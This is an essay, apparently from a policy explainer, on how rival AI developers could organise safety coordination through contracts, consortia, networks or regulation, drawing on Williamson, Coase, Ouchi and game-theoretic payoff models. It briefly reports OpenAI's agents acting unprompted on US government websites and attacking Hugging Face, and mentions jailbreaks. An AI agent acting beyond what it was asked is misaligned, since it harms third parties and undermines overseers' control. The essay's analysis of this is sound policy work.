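# Markets, hierarchies or networks: how competing AI developers can coordinate on safety

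## What must rival AI developers coordinate on, and why is it hard?

Frontier AI developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In December 2026 the leaders are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose AI laboratory is Google DeepMind. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also build large models, as do Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. They compete for customers, researchers, chips and investment.

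Rival developers also face the same dangers. A powerful model can help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and an AI agent (a model that uses tools such as a web browser to carry out long tasks by itself) can do things nobody asked it to do. Safeguards take time and money. A developer that adds them while its rivals don't may fall behind, and the public ends up little safer because the rivals' models still pose the danger.

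Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists ways in which competing developers could work together, from testing each other's models to stopping work at the same time. Most of that list, plus checks by outsiders, comes down to five safety tasks:

- Sharing threats and weaknesses means telling rivals about attacks and flaws. A developer that discovers a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, can warn others whose models may fall for the same trick.
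- Common tests and thresholds are agreed ways of measuring what a model can do, and agreed levels at which stronger safeguards become necessary. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran a pilot in which each tested the other's models.
- Incident reporting means disclosing accidents and near misses. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on US government websites, and it warned the agencies, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026).
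- Outside auditing means letting independent people check a developer's safety claims. Anthropic (2026) has undertaken, in certain circumstances, to show outside experts its risk reports with few or no passages removed.
- Pacing means holding back the rate at which model capabilities improve, so that safety work can keep up. An agreement that every developer will pause once a model crosses a danger threshold would be one way to do it.

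The tasks depend on each other. An auditor needs a threshold to audit against, and an accident at one company ought to change the tests at others. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes the core of a coordinated response as getting test results, records of commitments and incident information to flow between the parties.

Developers could organise this work through contracts, informal networks, consortia or state authority. Contracts are the market form. Independent parties, such as a developer and the testing firm it hires to attack its model, write down what each will do, and the courts or the freedom to deal elsewhere keep them to it. An informal network relies on lasting relations, reputation and returned favours between parties that stay independent, as when security staff at two rival companies call each other about an attack. A consortium is a standing organisation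 that companies create and fund for a shared task, which makes it a hybrid between a market and a hierarchy. The main one in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members Felstead lists as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. State authority is the strongest form of hierarchy, because a government can give orders and punish those who disobey. It reaches companies that would never join any voluntary arrangement, but only within its jurisdiction.

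### Why cutting corners pays

Two developers, A and B, can each be careful or cut corners on safety. The numbers below represent how well each company does overall.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A cuts corners** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Two rival developers, A and B, can face a prisoner's dilemma over safety. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3. If both cut corners, each gets 1. If only one cuts corners, it reaches the market first and gets 5, while the careful one gets 0. Each developer does better by cutting corners whatever the other does, so both end up with 1 when they could have had 3.

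*Safety and performance with competing managers*, by the blogger quevivasbien, gives a simple example with invented numbers. A risky shortcut triples a developer's payoff but carries a one-in-two chance of a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing. If both developers play safe, each gets 1. If only one takes the shortcut, it can expect 1.5 and its careful rival 0.5. If both take it, each can expect 0.75. Each developer therefore does better by taking the shortcut, whatever its rival does, even though both would be better off if both played safe. This happens because the risk-taker keeps the whole gain, while a disaster hits both.

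In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, an early statement of this problem for AI companies, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) asked why drug makers, who also gain from being first, don't race to the bottom on safety. They answered that liability, regulation and customers already make drug makers pay for much of the harm they cause. They expected all three pressures to be weaker in AI because buyers can't judge how safe a model is, regulators struggle to, and much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product.

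They also worked out when it is rational to be careful. If A believes B will be careful with probability *p*, the numbers in the table give A an expected payoff of 3*p* from being careful and 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1, from cutting corners. Cutting corners is better by *p* + 1, which is positive whatever *p* is. This gain grows with *p*, so the more A trusts B to be careful, the more tempting it is here to cut corners.

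According to Askell and colleagues, five factors help companies cooperate. One is trust, and the other four concern payoffs: a larger gain when both are careful, a smaller loss for a company that is careful alone, a smaller prize for cheating a careful rival, and a worse result when everyone cheats. Suppose that fines or lost customers cut the lone cheat's prize from 5 to 2. A now compares 3*p* with *p* + 1, so trust starts to matter, and A should be careful whenever it thinks B is more than 50% likely to be careful. One question about any form of organisation is therefore whether it can change the payoffs or only build trust. Repeated dealing can do some of both, since a company that cheats today may face retaliation tomorrow.

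Askell and colleagues acknowledged that this account is rough. Companies can take more or less care, may cut corners without realising it, and may be unable to tell whether anyone has broken an agreement. The argument also depends on a real advantage to being first, which they accepted might not exist.

### Where the table misleads

Some of the five tasks are not much like a prisoner's dilemma. If a jailbreak works on both A's and B's models, the two companies can fix it sooner by pooling what they know, and neither has to give up a sale. This is closer to a coordination game. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* explains that agreements in such games generally enforce themselves because nobody gains by breaking them.

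Coordination games can also be hard, because the parties may want different agreements. In the standard example, two friends would rather go to a concert together than alone, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky. Common tests probably pose the same problem, since every developer gains from having them but each prefers tests on which its own models do well.

Incident reporting and auditing are harder. A company that reports an accident gets bad press while its rivals learn from the report, and a company that lets auditors in risks exposing trade secrets. The table fits pacing best. A company that slows down loses part of its lead immediately, and any gain in safety benefits everyone, including the rival that kept going.

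Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, finds the same imbalance in preparing for accidents. Developers' published safety policies mostly cover prevention, such as tests, conditions for release and limits on use. They say much less about what several companies would do together if prevention failed. Mengesha's explanation is that everyone benefits from a joint response, while the burden falls on whoever has to slow down, narrow a release or keep staff on standby. Vagueness is also useful to a company, because publishing "if this happens, we will do that" leaves it less room to bargain with regulators and competitors.

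Uncertainty makes this worse. Mengesha points to experiments modelled on climate change, in which a group must contribute enough to avoid crossing a catastrophic threshold. When the players don't know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among people who understand the stakes and would prefer to cooperate. AI developers don't know where their thresholds are either. The proposed remedy is a registry, run by a public authority, in which developers, cloud providers and government agencies would file their responses to set scenarios in advance, perhaps with a bond that they would forfeit if they failed to act. The reason for expecting a shortfall in spending on response seems sound, but its size is unknown, because Mengesha argues largely by analogy with nuclear safety, pandemics and critical infrastructure and doesn't measure what developers spend.

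### More rivals, more risk

The table leaves out the number of firms racing and the resources each has. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a model that includes both. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or beat people across a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of getting there first, and safety, which lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays arrival. The model assumes that firms see enormous value in being first and that AGI built unsafely could end in catastrophe (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). The catastrophe would hit every firm, whichever one had caused it.

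In this model, when the same industry-wide resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, which makes AGI more dangerous when it arrives. Beyond a critical number of firms, reaching AGI has a negative expected value for the firms themselves. They race anyway, because a firm that dropped out would give up its chance of winning and still suffer any catastrophe another firm caused. Consolidation into fewer firms therefore lowers the risk.

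Limits on resources, such as caps on computing power, always delay AGI. They also make it safer when many firms are in the race, but below the critical number of firms they make it less safe, because a firm with more to spend puts some of the extra into safety. Whether to impose a cap therefore depends on which side of the critical number the industry is on, and theory alone can't settle that.

In the model, firms also have a selfish reason to want regulation. A firm that would like to slow down but would lose too much by doing so alone gains from a rule that also binds its rivals. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* quotes Bueno de Mesquita as suggesting that executives who ask for regulation while investing billions in the race may be consistent, and they need not be acting out of public spirit.

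In the Chicago model, if a firm can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. This conflicts with the payoff table, where a company that is careful alone gets nothing. The likely reason is that speed in the Chicago model is a matter of degree, so a firm can put more into safety when its rivals slow down. The result depends on competitors believing the commitment.

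*The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) is more pessimistic. In its model of the race, developers will stop only if they themselves bear the losses from ruin, and Tan calculates how much private liability would make waiting worthwhile again. But the harm may be larger than any company or insurer could pay for, a problem Askell and colleagues had already raised.

### Two companies acting alone

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) cites "a collective action problem": if one developer paused and others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections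 would set the pace." An executive told TIME, in a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

Rivals were only part of Anthropic's explanation. It also said that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that some safeguards it had planned might be impossible for one company to implement alone. Anthropic said the old policy had succeeded in pushing it to develop stronger safeguards, which had proved feasible to put in place, and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of the policy's publication. Their response gives some support to the idea that one firm's commitment can influence others, though writing a framework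 is a much smaller sacrifice than stopping work.

Anthropic retained some promises to delay but made them conditional on its competitors. If it has a clear lead, it will hold back until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead. If all its close competitors can make such a case, it will hold back until it can too. It does not promise to wait when a close competitor is careless, which is the case in the table where the careful company gets 0. Four revisions later, the July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still had the appendix on competitors. Anthropic conceded in February that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the commitment before anyone had seen how far keeping it would set the company back.

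OpenAI halted some work in the summer of 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face, an AI startup. In August it began requiring staff to pause a training run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a safety alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Anthropic, by contrast, had argued days earlier that its own safeguards were good enough for it not to slow down.

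OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, as it describes in *Managing frontier AI risk*. News of the pause came out hours after the disclosure about government websites. Condon reported that OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" and that it expected to pause again.

A company can therefore pause alone, but OpenAI's pause lasted eleven days and dealt with faults in its own agents, which it had plenty to gain from fixing. The promise that Anthropic withdrew had no end date and would have applied even if rivals raced ahead. In neither case did a developer give up its position for long to make everyone else safer.

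By September, the heads of both companies were calling for a general slowdown, but President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes." OpenAI has since promised to build voluntary standards with other frontier developers "with or without government support." In a later post, it said its pause put it at a competitive disadvantage and proposed shared rules requiring developers to show that their safeguards work before passing each new capability threshold. The proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

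## How does transaction cost theory choose between markets and hierarchies?

OpenAI's proposal for shared safety checks leaves open who would write the checks and who would enforce them. Economists use transaction cost theory to compare ways of organising such work, from contracts to state authority. The theory focuses on the costs of running an agreement: finding partners, bargaining, monitoring, enforcing the terms and changing them when circumstances change. It predicts that people will mostly choose the form of organisation with the lowest such costs.

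Textbooks in the 1930s described prices as coordinating the economy, yet inside every company managers coordinated people by telling them what to do. Transaction cost theory grew out of *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), in which Coase asked what decides between the two methods. He answered that markets are costly to use, because a company that buys everything it needs has to discover prices and negotiate a separate contract for each purchase. Employing people can be cheaper. By the same reasoning, a firm should stop growing when organising one more transaction internally costs as much as leaving it to the market.

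For decades economists did little with Coase's idea. Coase called his own paper "much cited and little used", a remark Williamson (1988) repeats in *The Logic of Economic Organization*. Nobody could measure transaction costs directly, so anyone could explain any arrangement after the fact by assuming its transaction costs were low.

Oliver Williamson, a Berkeley economist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize, made the idea testable by identifying features of a transaction that are observable in advance and should make one form cheaper than another. By 1979 he had settled on three: asset specificity, uncertainty and frequency.

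### Why contracts go wrong

Williamson assumes that people have bounded rationality, meaning they intend to act rationally but can't foresee everything, so every complex contract has gaps. He also assumes opportunism, which Williamson (1991), in *Strategizing, Economizing, and Economic Organization*, defines as "self-interest seeking with guile". Some people will mislead a partner or exploit a gap if enough is at stake.

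The theory needs to assume both that people have limited foresight and that some will cheat. As Williamson explains in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), people with perfect foresight could write a contract that covered everything, leaving cheats nothing to exploit. Gaps in a contract would not matter if people were perfectly honest, because they could promise to fill them fairly.

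In Williamson's view, the harm done by gaps in a contract depends above all on asset specificity, which is how much value an investment loses if its owner moves it to another partner or use. Suppose a testing firm spends a year building tools around one developer's internal systems. Dozens of firms could have bid at the start. A year later, the developer can't easily replace the firm, and the firm can't easily sell its tools to anyone else, so each can press the other for better terms. Williamson calls this shift from many possible partners to very few the "fundamental transformation".

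Uncertainty covers both events that the contract didn't anticipate and the difficulty of telling whether a partner has kept its word. Frequency matters because special arrangements, such as a joint committee, cost money to set up, and only repeated dealings recover that cost. But frequent dealings can also reduce the need for such arrangements. Tadelis and Williamson (2012) note in *Transaction Cost Economics* that a company expecting more business has a reputation to protect, so a plain contract may be enough to keep it honest.

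Their model shows why specificity and uncertainty are worse together. The buyer faces a costly renegotiation only if some disturbance forces a change to the contract and no other supplier can step in. If the first has probability *d* and the second has probability *s*, the probability of both is *s* × *d*. For example, if *d* is 40% and *s* is 50%, it is 20%. For a standard product, *s* is zero, and the buyer can respond to any disturbance by switching suppliers.

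The 1985 book matches forms of organisation to these features. Standard goods belong in the market, however often people buy them. For occasional deals with specialised investment, Williamson recommends a contract plus an independent third party, such as an architect who decides what a building contract requires. Frequent deals with moderately specialised investment suit a long-term partnership. If deals are frequent and the investment has hardly any other use, a single owner should take over both sides.

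### Market, hybrid and hierarchy compared

Williamson's 1991 article *Comparative Economic Organization* made the middle ground between markets and hierarchies a separate form, the hybrid, which includes alliances, joint ventures and franchises.

| | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Incentives** | Strong | Medium | Weak |
| **Administrative control** | Weak | Medium | Strong |
| **Autonomous adaptation** | Strong | Medium | Weak |
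| **Coordinated adaptation** | Weak | Medium | Strong |
| **Contract law** | Courts enforce the letter of the contract | Flexible contract, often with arbitration | Courts stay out of internal disputes |

Incentives are strong in a market because an independent company keeps its profits. A division of a larger firm doesn't, so it has less reason to cut costs but also less reason to resist when head office asks it to help another division.

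Williamson took adaptation, or responding to change, to be the main problem that any organisation has to solve. In autonomous adaptation, each party reacts to prices without consulting anyone. Tadelis and Williamson cite 2008, when fuel prices rose sharply and carmakers responded by investing in vehicles that used other sources of energy. Coordinated adaptation is necessary when the parties would otherwise hinder each other. Their example is the 787 airliner, which Boeing outsourced on a scale it had never tried before. Suppliers were busy with their own problems, the aircraft ran seriously late, and matters improved after Boeing bought the company that made the fuselage.

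Williamson argues in the 1991 article that each form also has its own kind of contract law. Two strangers in a market can go to court over the exact wording of their contract. Partners in a hybrid treat the contract as a rough framework, adjust it as they go and take serious disputes to an arbitrator, with the courts as a last resort. Inside a firm, one division generally can't sue another, so management makes the final decision. Williamson calls the courts' refusal to hear these disputes forbearance.

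Williamson argues that a company that buys its supplier can't make a believable promise to step in only when that helps both. This is his explanation, repeated in his Nobel lecture, for why the economy isn't one giant firm even though a boss can coordinate so well. Williamson (2009), in *Transaction Cost Economics*, points out that the new owner controls the accounts and can shift profits to itself, while the supplier's managers have less reason to look after equipment they no longer own. The same problem would arise if one AI developer bought another and promised to interfere only for safety's sake, since the buyer would decide what counted as safety.

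The table also treats networks as somewhere between market and hierarchy, although the sociologist Walter Powell objected that they are a separate form altogether.

### When each form is cheapest

Williamson plotted the cost of each form against asset specificity. The market is cheapest at first, because it needs no committees or managers, but its cost climbs fastest as the parties become dependent on each other. Hierarchy is expensive from the start, but its cost climbs slowly, and the hybrid lies between the two.

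Let *k* be the contracting hazard, which rises with asset specificity. As an invented example, suppose that governing a transaction costs 2 + 4*k* through the market, 5 + 2*k* through a hybrid and 11 + *k* through a hierarchy.

| Hazard | Market | Hybrid | Hierarchy | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | 6 | 7 | 12 | Market |
| *k* = 3 | 14 | 11 | 14 | Hybrid |
| *k* = 8 | 34 | 21 | 19 | Hierarchy |

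The market and the hybrid cost the same at *k* = 1.5 (2 + 4*k* = 5 + 2*k*), and the hybrid and hierarchy cost the same at *k* = 6 (5 + 2*k* = 11 + *k*). Between those values, the hybrid is cheapest. Without hybrids, people would switch from market to hierarchy at *k* = 3, where both cost 14 and a hybrid would have cost 11.

Greater uncertainty can eliminate the range of *k* in which the hybrid is cheapest. A buyer in a market can change course alone, and a boss can order a change, but partners in a hybrid have to agree on it, which takes time. Extra uncertainty would raise the cost of all three, but only the difference matters here, so suppose it adds *u* to the hybrid's cost and nothing to the others. The hybrid is then cheapest between *k* = (3 + *u*)/2 and *k* = 6 − *u*. With *u* = 1 that range runs from 2 to 5, and with *u* = 2 from 2.5 to 4. At *u* = 3 the two ends meet at *k* = 3 and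 the range disappears.

In the 1985 book, Williamson described two ways partners might abandon an arrangement between market and hierarchy. They could give up the special features they wanted and buy something standard, or keep those features and bring the work inside one firm. Ten years earlier he had believed that such middle forms were unstable, but by 1985 he thought they were very common and that well-designed contracts could often keep them going.

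The claim that frequent disturbances squeeze out hybrids is one of the shakier parts of the theory. *"Disturbances" in Transaction Cost Economics* (2007), a post on the blog Organizations and Markets, asks why frequency should matter if the partners can see the disturbances coming. Predictability seems more important, and the post found virtually no empirical work on how stable hybrids are. The objection looks right. An AI consortium can plan for a new model every few months by scheduling a review of its tests at each release. Discovering that a model has a dangerous ability nobody was testing for would strain the consortium much more.

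### What the theory predicts for the five safety tasks

The ratings below apply Williamson's theory to AI safety. They are judgements, so anyone who rates a task differently may get a different prediction. The column on checking separately shows one part of uncertainty, whether others can tell that a developer has kept its promises.

| Task | Specificity | Uncertainty | Frequency | Ease of checking | Predicted form |
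|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sharing threats and weaknesses** | Low to medium | High | High | Easy for what a rival shares, hard for what it withholds | Loose hybrid or network |
| **Common tests and thresholds** | Medium | High | High | Medium | Hybrid with permanent staff |
| **Incident reporting** | Low | High | Low for serious accidents | Hard | Hierarchy |
| **Outside auditing** | Medium to high | Medium | Occasional | Hard | Contract plus an independent third party |
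| **Pacing** | Very high | Very high | Low | Hard | Hierarchy |

A warning about a jailbreak is useful to any developer whose model has the same weakness, so the information isn't very specific. If the parties fall out, they lose the secure channel between them and their staff's familiarity with each other. Selling warnings one at a time would be difficult because a buyer can't tell what a warning is worth before seeing it. Williamson criticised Coase for overlooking how much room for opportunism there is in markets for information. A lasting relationship avoids this problem because each side expects to receive warnings as well as give them. The high uncertainty shouldn't matter much, since a company doesn't need anyone's consent to send a warning.

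Common tests do need the developers' consent. A developer that builds its release process around a shared test loses much of that investment if the others stop using the test, because its results can no longer be compared with theirs. Models also outgrow tests, so the group has to keep agreeing on replacements. These conditions favour a hybrid with permanent staff, such as a consortium or standards body. But uncertainty is also most likely to make a hybrid unworkable for this task. If agreeing on a test takes longer than building the next model, the theory favours an authority that can decide without the developers' consent.

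For incident reporting, transaction cost theory favours an authority that can inspect records, because a developer knows what went wrong inside its systems and outsiders don't. A rival that has heard nothing can't tell whether there was no accident or just no report, and a contract that requires reporting isn't much use if nobody can detect a breach. Considering asset specificity alone would wrongly leave the task to the market, since writing a report takes little specialised investment.

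Auditors resemble the testing firm described earlier. Many could bid for the work, but the one that gets it has to learn the developer's systems and earn access to its secrets, which makes it hard to replace. Big audits are also infrequent, perhaps one for each major model. These conditions are close to those of the building contract with its architect, and they suggest a contract between developer and auditor, with an independent party to decide what the auditor may see and what counts as passing.

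Pacing is the extreme case. A developer that slows down wants particular rivals to slow down at the same time. If they cheat, it can't recover the lost months or use its restraint in a deal with different rivals. Nobody can specify in advance every capability that would justify a pause, and much of the evidence about whether a company is still training is in private data centres. The low frequency counts slightly against a permanent authority, which would be expensive to maintain for something that may happen once or never, but the other ratings all favour hierarchy.

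Hierarchy here could mean a merger, since a hierarchy in Williamson's sense normally has a single owner. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also favoured fewer firms. If the developers stay separate, only governments can give all of them orders, which isn't quite what Williamson meant by hierarchy. Divisions of one firm have little reason to fight head office because they don't keep their own profits. A regulated developer does keep its profits, so it has a motive to evade the rules. Tadelis and Williamson call strong incentives combined with strong outside control a "recipe for conflict" and list no form of organisation that uses it. The combination does exist, since governments regulate profit-seeking companies, and Williamson later treated public agencies as a separate form of organisation. But a regulator can expect less cooperation from developers than head office gets from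 its divisions.

### How the theory has fared in tests

Researchers have tested the theory hundreds of times, mostly by studying whether companies make something themselves, buy it or form an alliance. *Make, buy, or ally* (Geyskens, Steenkamp and Kumar, 2006), the largest synthesis used here, combined 557 correlations from 200 studies, with a total sample of 91,006, and corrected them for measurement error and other distortions. The results supported eight of the paper's eleven hypotheses.

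Their estimates appear below. Zero means no effect. A positive number means companies facing more of the hazard tended to leave the market for the form in that column, and a negative number means they tended to stay in the market.

| Hazard | Hierarchy over market | Partnership over market |
|---|---|---|
| Asset specificity | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| Unpredictable volume | 0.07 | −0.24 |
| Unpredictable technology | −0.14 | −0.14 |
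| Difficulty checking performance | 0.13 | −0.05 |

The effects were in the direction that Geyskens and colleagues expected, but they were modest. The simple correlation between asset specificity and hierarchy was only 0.16, so specificity accounts for less than 3% of the variation in what companies chose. The link between specificity and partnership was stronger, although the researchers suspected that this was partly because studies usually measure partnership by asking managers for their impressions.

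Two of the failures concern central claims of the theory. Williamson had called asset specificity the "big locomotive", yet the three kinds of uncertainty together had a larger effect than specificity. He had also argued that specificity and uncertainty cause problems when they occur together, as in the *s* × *d* calculation. Of the 21 studies that reported testing for such combinations in the choice of hierarchy, only 10 found a significant effect, and studies that found no effect may not have reported the test.

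David and Han's 2004 review of 63 articles counted how many results were statistically significant. According to Geyskens and colleagues, it concluded that the theory predicted hierarchy better than partnership. Their own analysis found the reverse, and it deserves more weight because it used more than three times as many articles and measured the size of effects. Results still varied widely between studies, and none of the ten study characteristics they examined, such as country and industry, explained why.

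Williamson was more confident. In his Nobel lecture he counted over 800 tests by 2006 and called them "broadly corroborative", citing Jeffrey Macher and Barak Richman's review, *Transaction Cost Economics*. The review found considerable support for many of the theory's central claims, but also theoretical and empirical problems that still needed work.

The result on checking performance may be the most useful for AI safety. Companies that can't easily tell whether a partner has delivered tend to prefer hierarchy to the market, which fits the prediction for incident reporting. The result on technology is less encouraging for common tests, because companies avoid both hierarchy and partnership when technology is unpredictable. They don't want to be stuck with something that may soon be obsolete, and AI developers have the same reason to resist binding themselves to a test while the methods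 are changing fast.

Geyskens and colleagues also found too few studies to compare partnerships directly with hierarchies, so they could test when companies leave the market but not when they should move from a partnership to a hierarchy. In the worked example, this second move, from hybrid to authority, happens at *k* = 6. For AI developers it is roughly the choice between a consortium and the state, on which AI policy needs evidence. The studies also cover companies arranging their own business, not competitors agreeing to restrain themselves.

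### Do controls breed the behaviour they guard against?

Some critics think the theory does damage when managers believe it. In *Bad for practice*, Ghoshal and Moran (1996) criticised Williamson's version in particular, which is meant to influence what managers do as well as explain it. As Geyskens and colleagues summarise the objection, the assumption of opportunism can be self-fulfilling. Managers who expect cheating impose controls, the controls make people feel distrusted and behave more opportunistically, and the managers conclude that they were right.

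Williamson was already defending the assumption before that article, and *Opportunism and its Critics* (Williamson, 1993) described it as controversial. In his Nobel lecture he conceded that most people do what they say most of the time, and some do more, without stopping to calculate whether it pays. But he thought organisations have to prepare for the exceptions, when something unexpected happens and the stakes are high enough to tempt people who normally cooperate.

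This is a good answer to the complaint that the theory is too cynical about human nature, but it doesn't really answer Ghoshal and Moran, who argue that controls change how people behave. Geyskens and colleagues said they had rebutted the critics, because companies that chose hierarchy in response to contracting hazards performed better. But the effect was small (0.10, against 0.44 for partnership), and better performance doesn't show that controls leave people as honest as they were. A safety regime could have the same problem. If inspectors treat every near-miss report as an admission of wrongdoing, developers will learn to write fewer reports, which will give the inspectors more reason to distrust them.

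### Who bears the costs

The theory's most serious limitation for AI safety is that it identifies the cheapest arrangement for the parties to a contract, while most of the harm from unsafe AI would fall on other people.

Coase had dealt with harm to outsiders in a 1960 article, "The Problem of Social Cost". He argued that if bargaining cost nothing, the people creating a risk and the people exposed to it would negotiate an efficient outcome, whichever side the law favored. With AI, the public could pay developers to be careful, or developers could pay the public to accept the danger. But bargaining isn't free, and Coase wanted economists to study a world where it costs something. Hundreds of millions of people can't negotiate with an AI company over a small chance of catastrophe, and many of them don't know they are exposed to one.

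In the worked example at *k* = 1, the market costs the parties 6, the hybrid 7 and hierarchy 12, so they choose the market. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the expected harm to outsiders is 20 under the market, 12 under the hybrid and 5 under hierarchy. The totals are then 26, 19 and 17. Hierarchy has the lowest total, but the parties still choose the market because hierarchy would cost them 6 more, and the reduction of 15 in expected harm would benefit outsiders.

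Harm to outsiders probably matters most in auditing. A developer and its auditor may both be happy with a quick, friendly audit that keeps the developer's costs down and wins the auditor another contract. Because they have no dispute, a theory about disputes between contracting parties doesn't address the problem. The public would want a stricter audit, which is a reason to let someone other than the developer choose the auditor or set the terms. Harm to outsiders also strengthens the existing case for using hierarchy to coordinate pacing.

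A government would not necessarily do better. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson complained that policy analysts noticed the costs of private contracting but assumed that public action had none. He proposed presuming that an existing arrangement is efficient unless someone can describe a feasible alternative that is still better after counting the cost of introducing it. This is a fair test for a proposed AI regulator, provided it counts the effects on people who never signed the contract. In the example, a regulator that could bring about the hierarchy outcome would be worth having if setting it up cost less than 9, the difference between 26 and 17.

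## How do informal networks hold rivals to shared practices?

Powell's *Neither Market nor Hierarchy* (1990) disputed Williamson's view of networks as hybrids, presenting them instead as a workable form of organisation in which people communicate regularly and return favours. Its examples came from craft trades, high-technology industries, regional economies and fields where large firms had once done everything themselves.

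P2P Foundation's *Forms of Economic Organization* quotes Powell as writing that partners in a network give up the right to pursue their own interests at each other's expense. Under a contract, each side may take whatever the wording allows. But David Ronfeldt comments on the same page that such restraint often occurs in other settings too.

If Williamson is right, AI developers who rely on a network should add formal safeguards as the stakes rise, but if Powell is right, heavy safeguards could spoil the goodwill the network depends on. Ghoshal and Moran made a similar argument about controls inside companies.

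In *Markets, Bureaucracies, and Clans*, Ouchi (1980) started from Williamson's theory but arrived at a third form, the clan. He asked how hard it is to measure each party's contribution and how far the parties' goals conflict.

| How hard is performance to measure? | How far do goals conflict? | What works |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy** | A lot | Market |
| **Fairly hard** | Moderately | Bureaucracy |
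| **Very hard** | Very little | Clan |
| **Very hard** | A lot | Perhaps nothing, so control becomes ceremonial |

A steel mill with 10,000 workers employs them rather than hiring each as an independent contractor, because nobody could say how much each had added to a tonne of steel. Supervisors judge their work instead. When the work is too ambiguous even for supervisors to judge, Ouchi thought the only remaining solution was a group of people who want the same thing, which he called a clan. His main example was Japanese firms that hired inexperienced workers, taught them to see the company's goals as their own and paid them by length of service, but a profession can also be a clan.

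In Williamson's scheme, transactions move from markets to hybrids to hierarchy as they get harder, while in Ouchi's, people rely on shared values when hierarchy no longer works.

Much AI safety work is very hard to measure, so the outcome depends on how far goals conflict. Safety researchers at different companies may well want the same thing, so they could form something like a clan. Their employers compete for customers and belong in the last row of the table. Ouchi was only speculating about that row, and his example was schools, which people trust without much evidence of what they achieve. A widely praised safety pledge that nobody can check would be similar.

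### What keeps partners in line

The simplest mechanism is reciprocity. A security engineer who warns a rival about attacks can stop if the rival sends no warnings back. Adler (2001), in *Market, Hierarchy, and Trust*, argues that trust handles knowledge better than prices or orders do.

Reciprocity depends on how much a cheat loses by being excluded. In *Reciprocal Exchange*, Kranton (1996) modelled people who can either trade favours or buy what they need. The more people trade favours, the harder it is to find a seller, and the easier it becomes to enforce reciprocity. A large market has the opposite effect and can destroy reciprocal exchange even where that exchange is more efficient. For example, if a security firm began selling good reports on jailbreaks, a developer that had stopped contributing to the network could buy them.

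Reputation widens the punishment for cheating. If developer B misuses a warning from A, C and D may hear about it and stop sharing with B as well. This works best in a small industry where people talk, and only if someone notices the cheating.

Professional norms can partly fill that gap, because people who believe in a rule follow it even when nobody is watching. Many security researchers, for instance, think it wrong to publish a flaw before privately warning whoever can fix it. But norms are fragile. According to Ouchi, clan members judge each other through subtle signals that would not count as evidence in a contract dispute. If some members start cheating, the others have no good way to prove it.

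Staff who change jobs take norms and friendships with them. John Schulman co-founded OpenAI, moved to Anthropic and then became chief scientist of the AI developer Thinking Machines. Jan Leike led alignment work at OpenAI before moving to Anthropic. Ouchi cites the view of Elton Mayo, an early researcher on industrial work, that unstable employment is the main threat to a clan, because people leave before they have absorbed its values. Job-hopping probably weakens the clan inside a single company but strengthens one that covers the whole profession. Staff who move also take trade secrets to rivals, which gives employers a reason to discourage the contacts that a network needs.

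Ties between firms can become too close. Uzzi (1996) found that New York clothing firms in networks were more likely to survive than those that kept business partners at arm's length, but that beyond a threshold, closer ties made survival less likely. Uzzi argued that firms that dealt only with a few familiar partners stopped getting new information. A handful of AI developers that test only each other's models could develop the same blind spots.

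### When repeated dealing is enough

In the payoff table from the first section, a company that cuts corners while its rival is careful gets 5 instead of 3. If they face this choice only once, the company should cut corners. Suppose instead that they face it every year, and that each stays careful until the other cheats, then cuts corners for good.

Let *w* be the weight a company gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's. Staying careful is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Cheating brings 5 this year and 1 in every later year, worth 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). Multiplying both by (1 − *w*) shows that staying careful is at least as good when

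3 ≥ 5(1 − *w*) + *w*, or *w* ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = ½.

The numerator is what a developer gains immediately by cheating. The denominator is the payoff from cheating minus what the developer gets each year after cooperation collapses.

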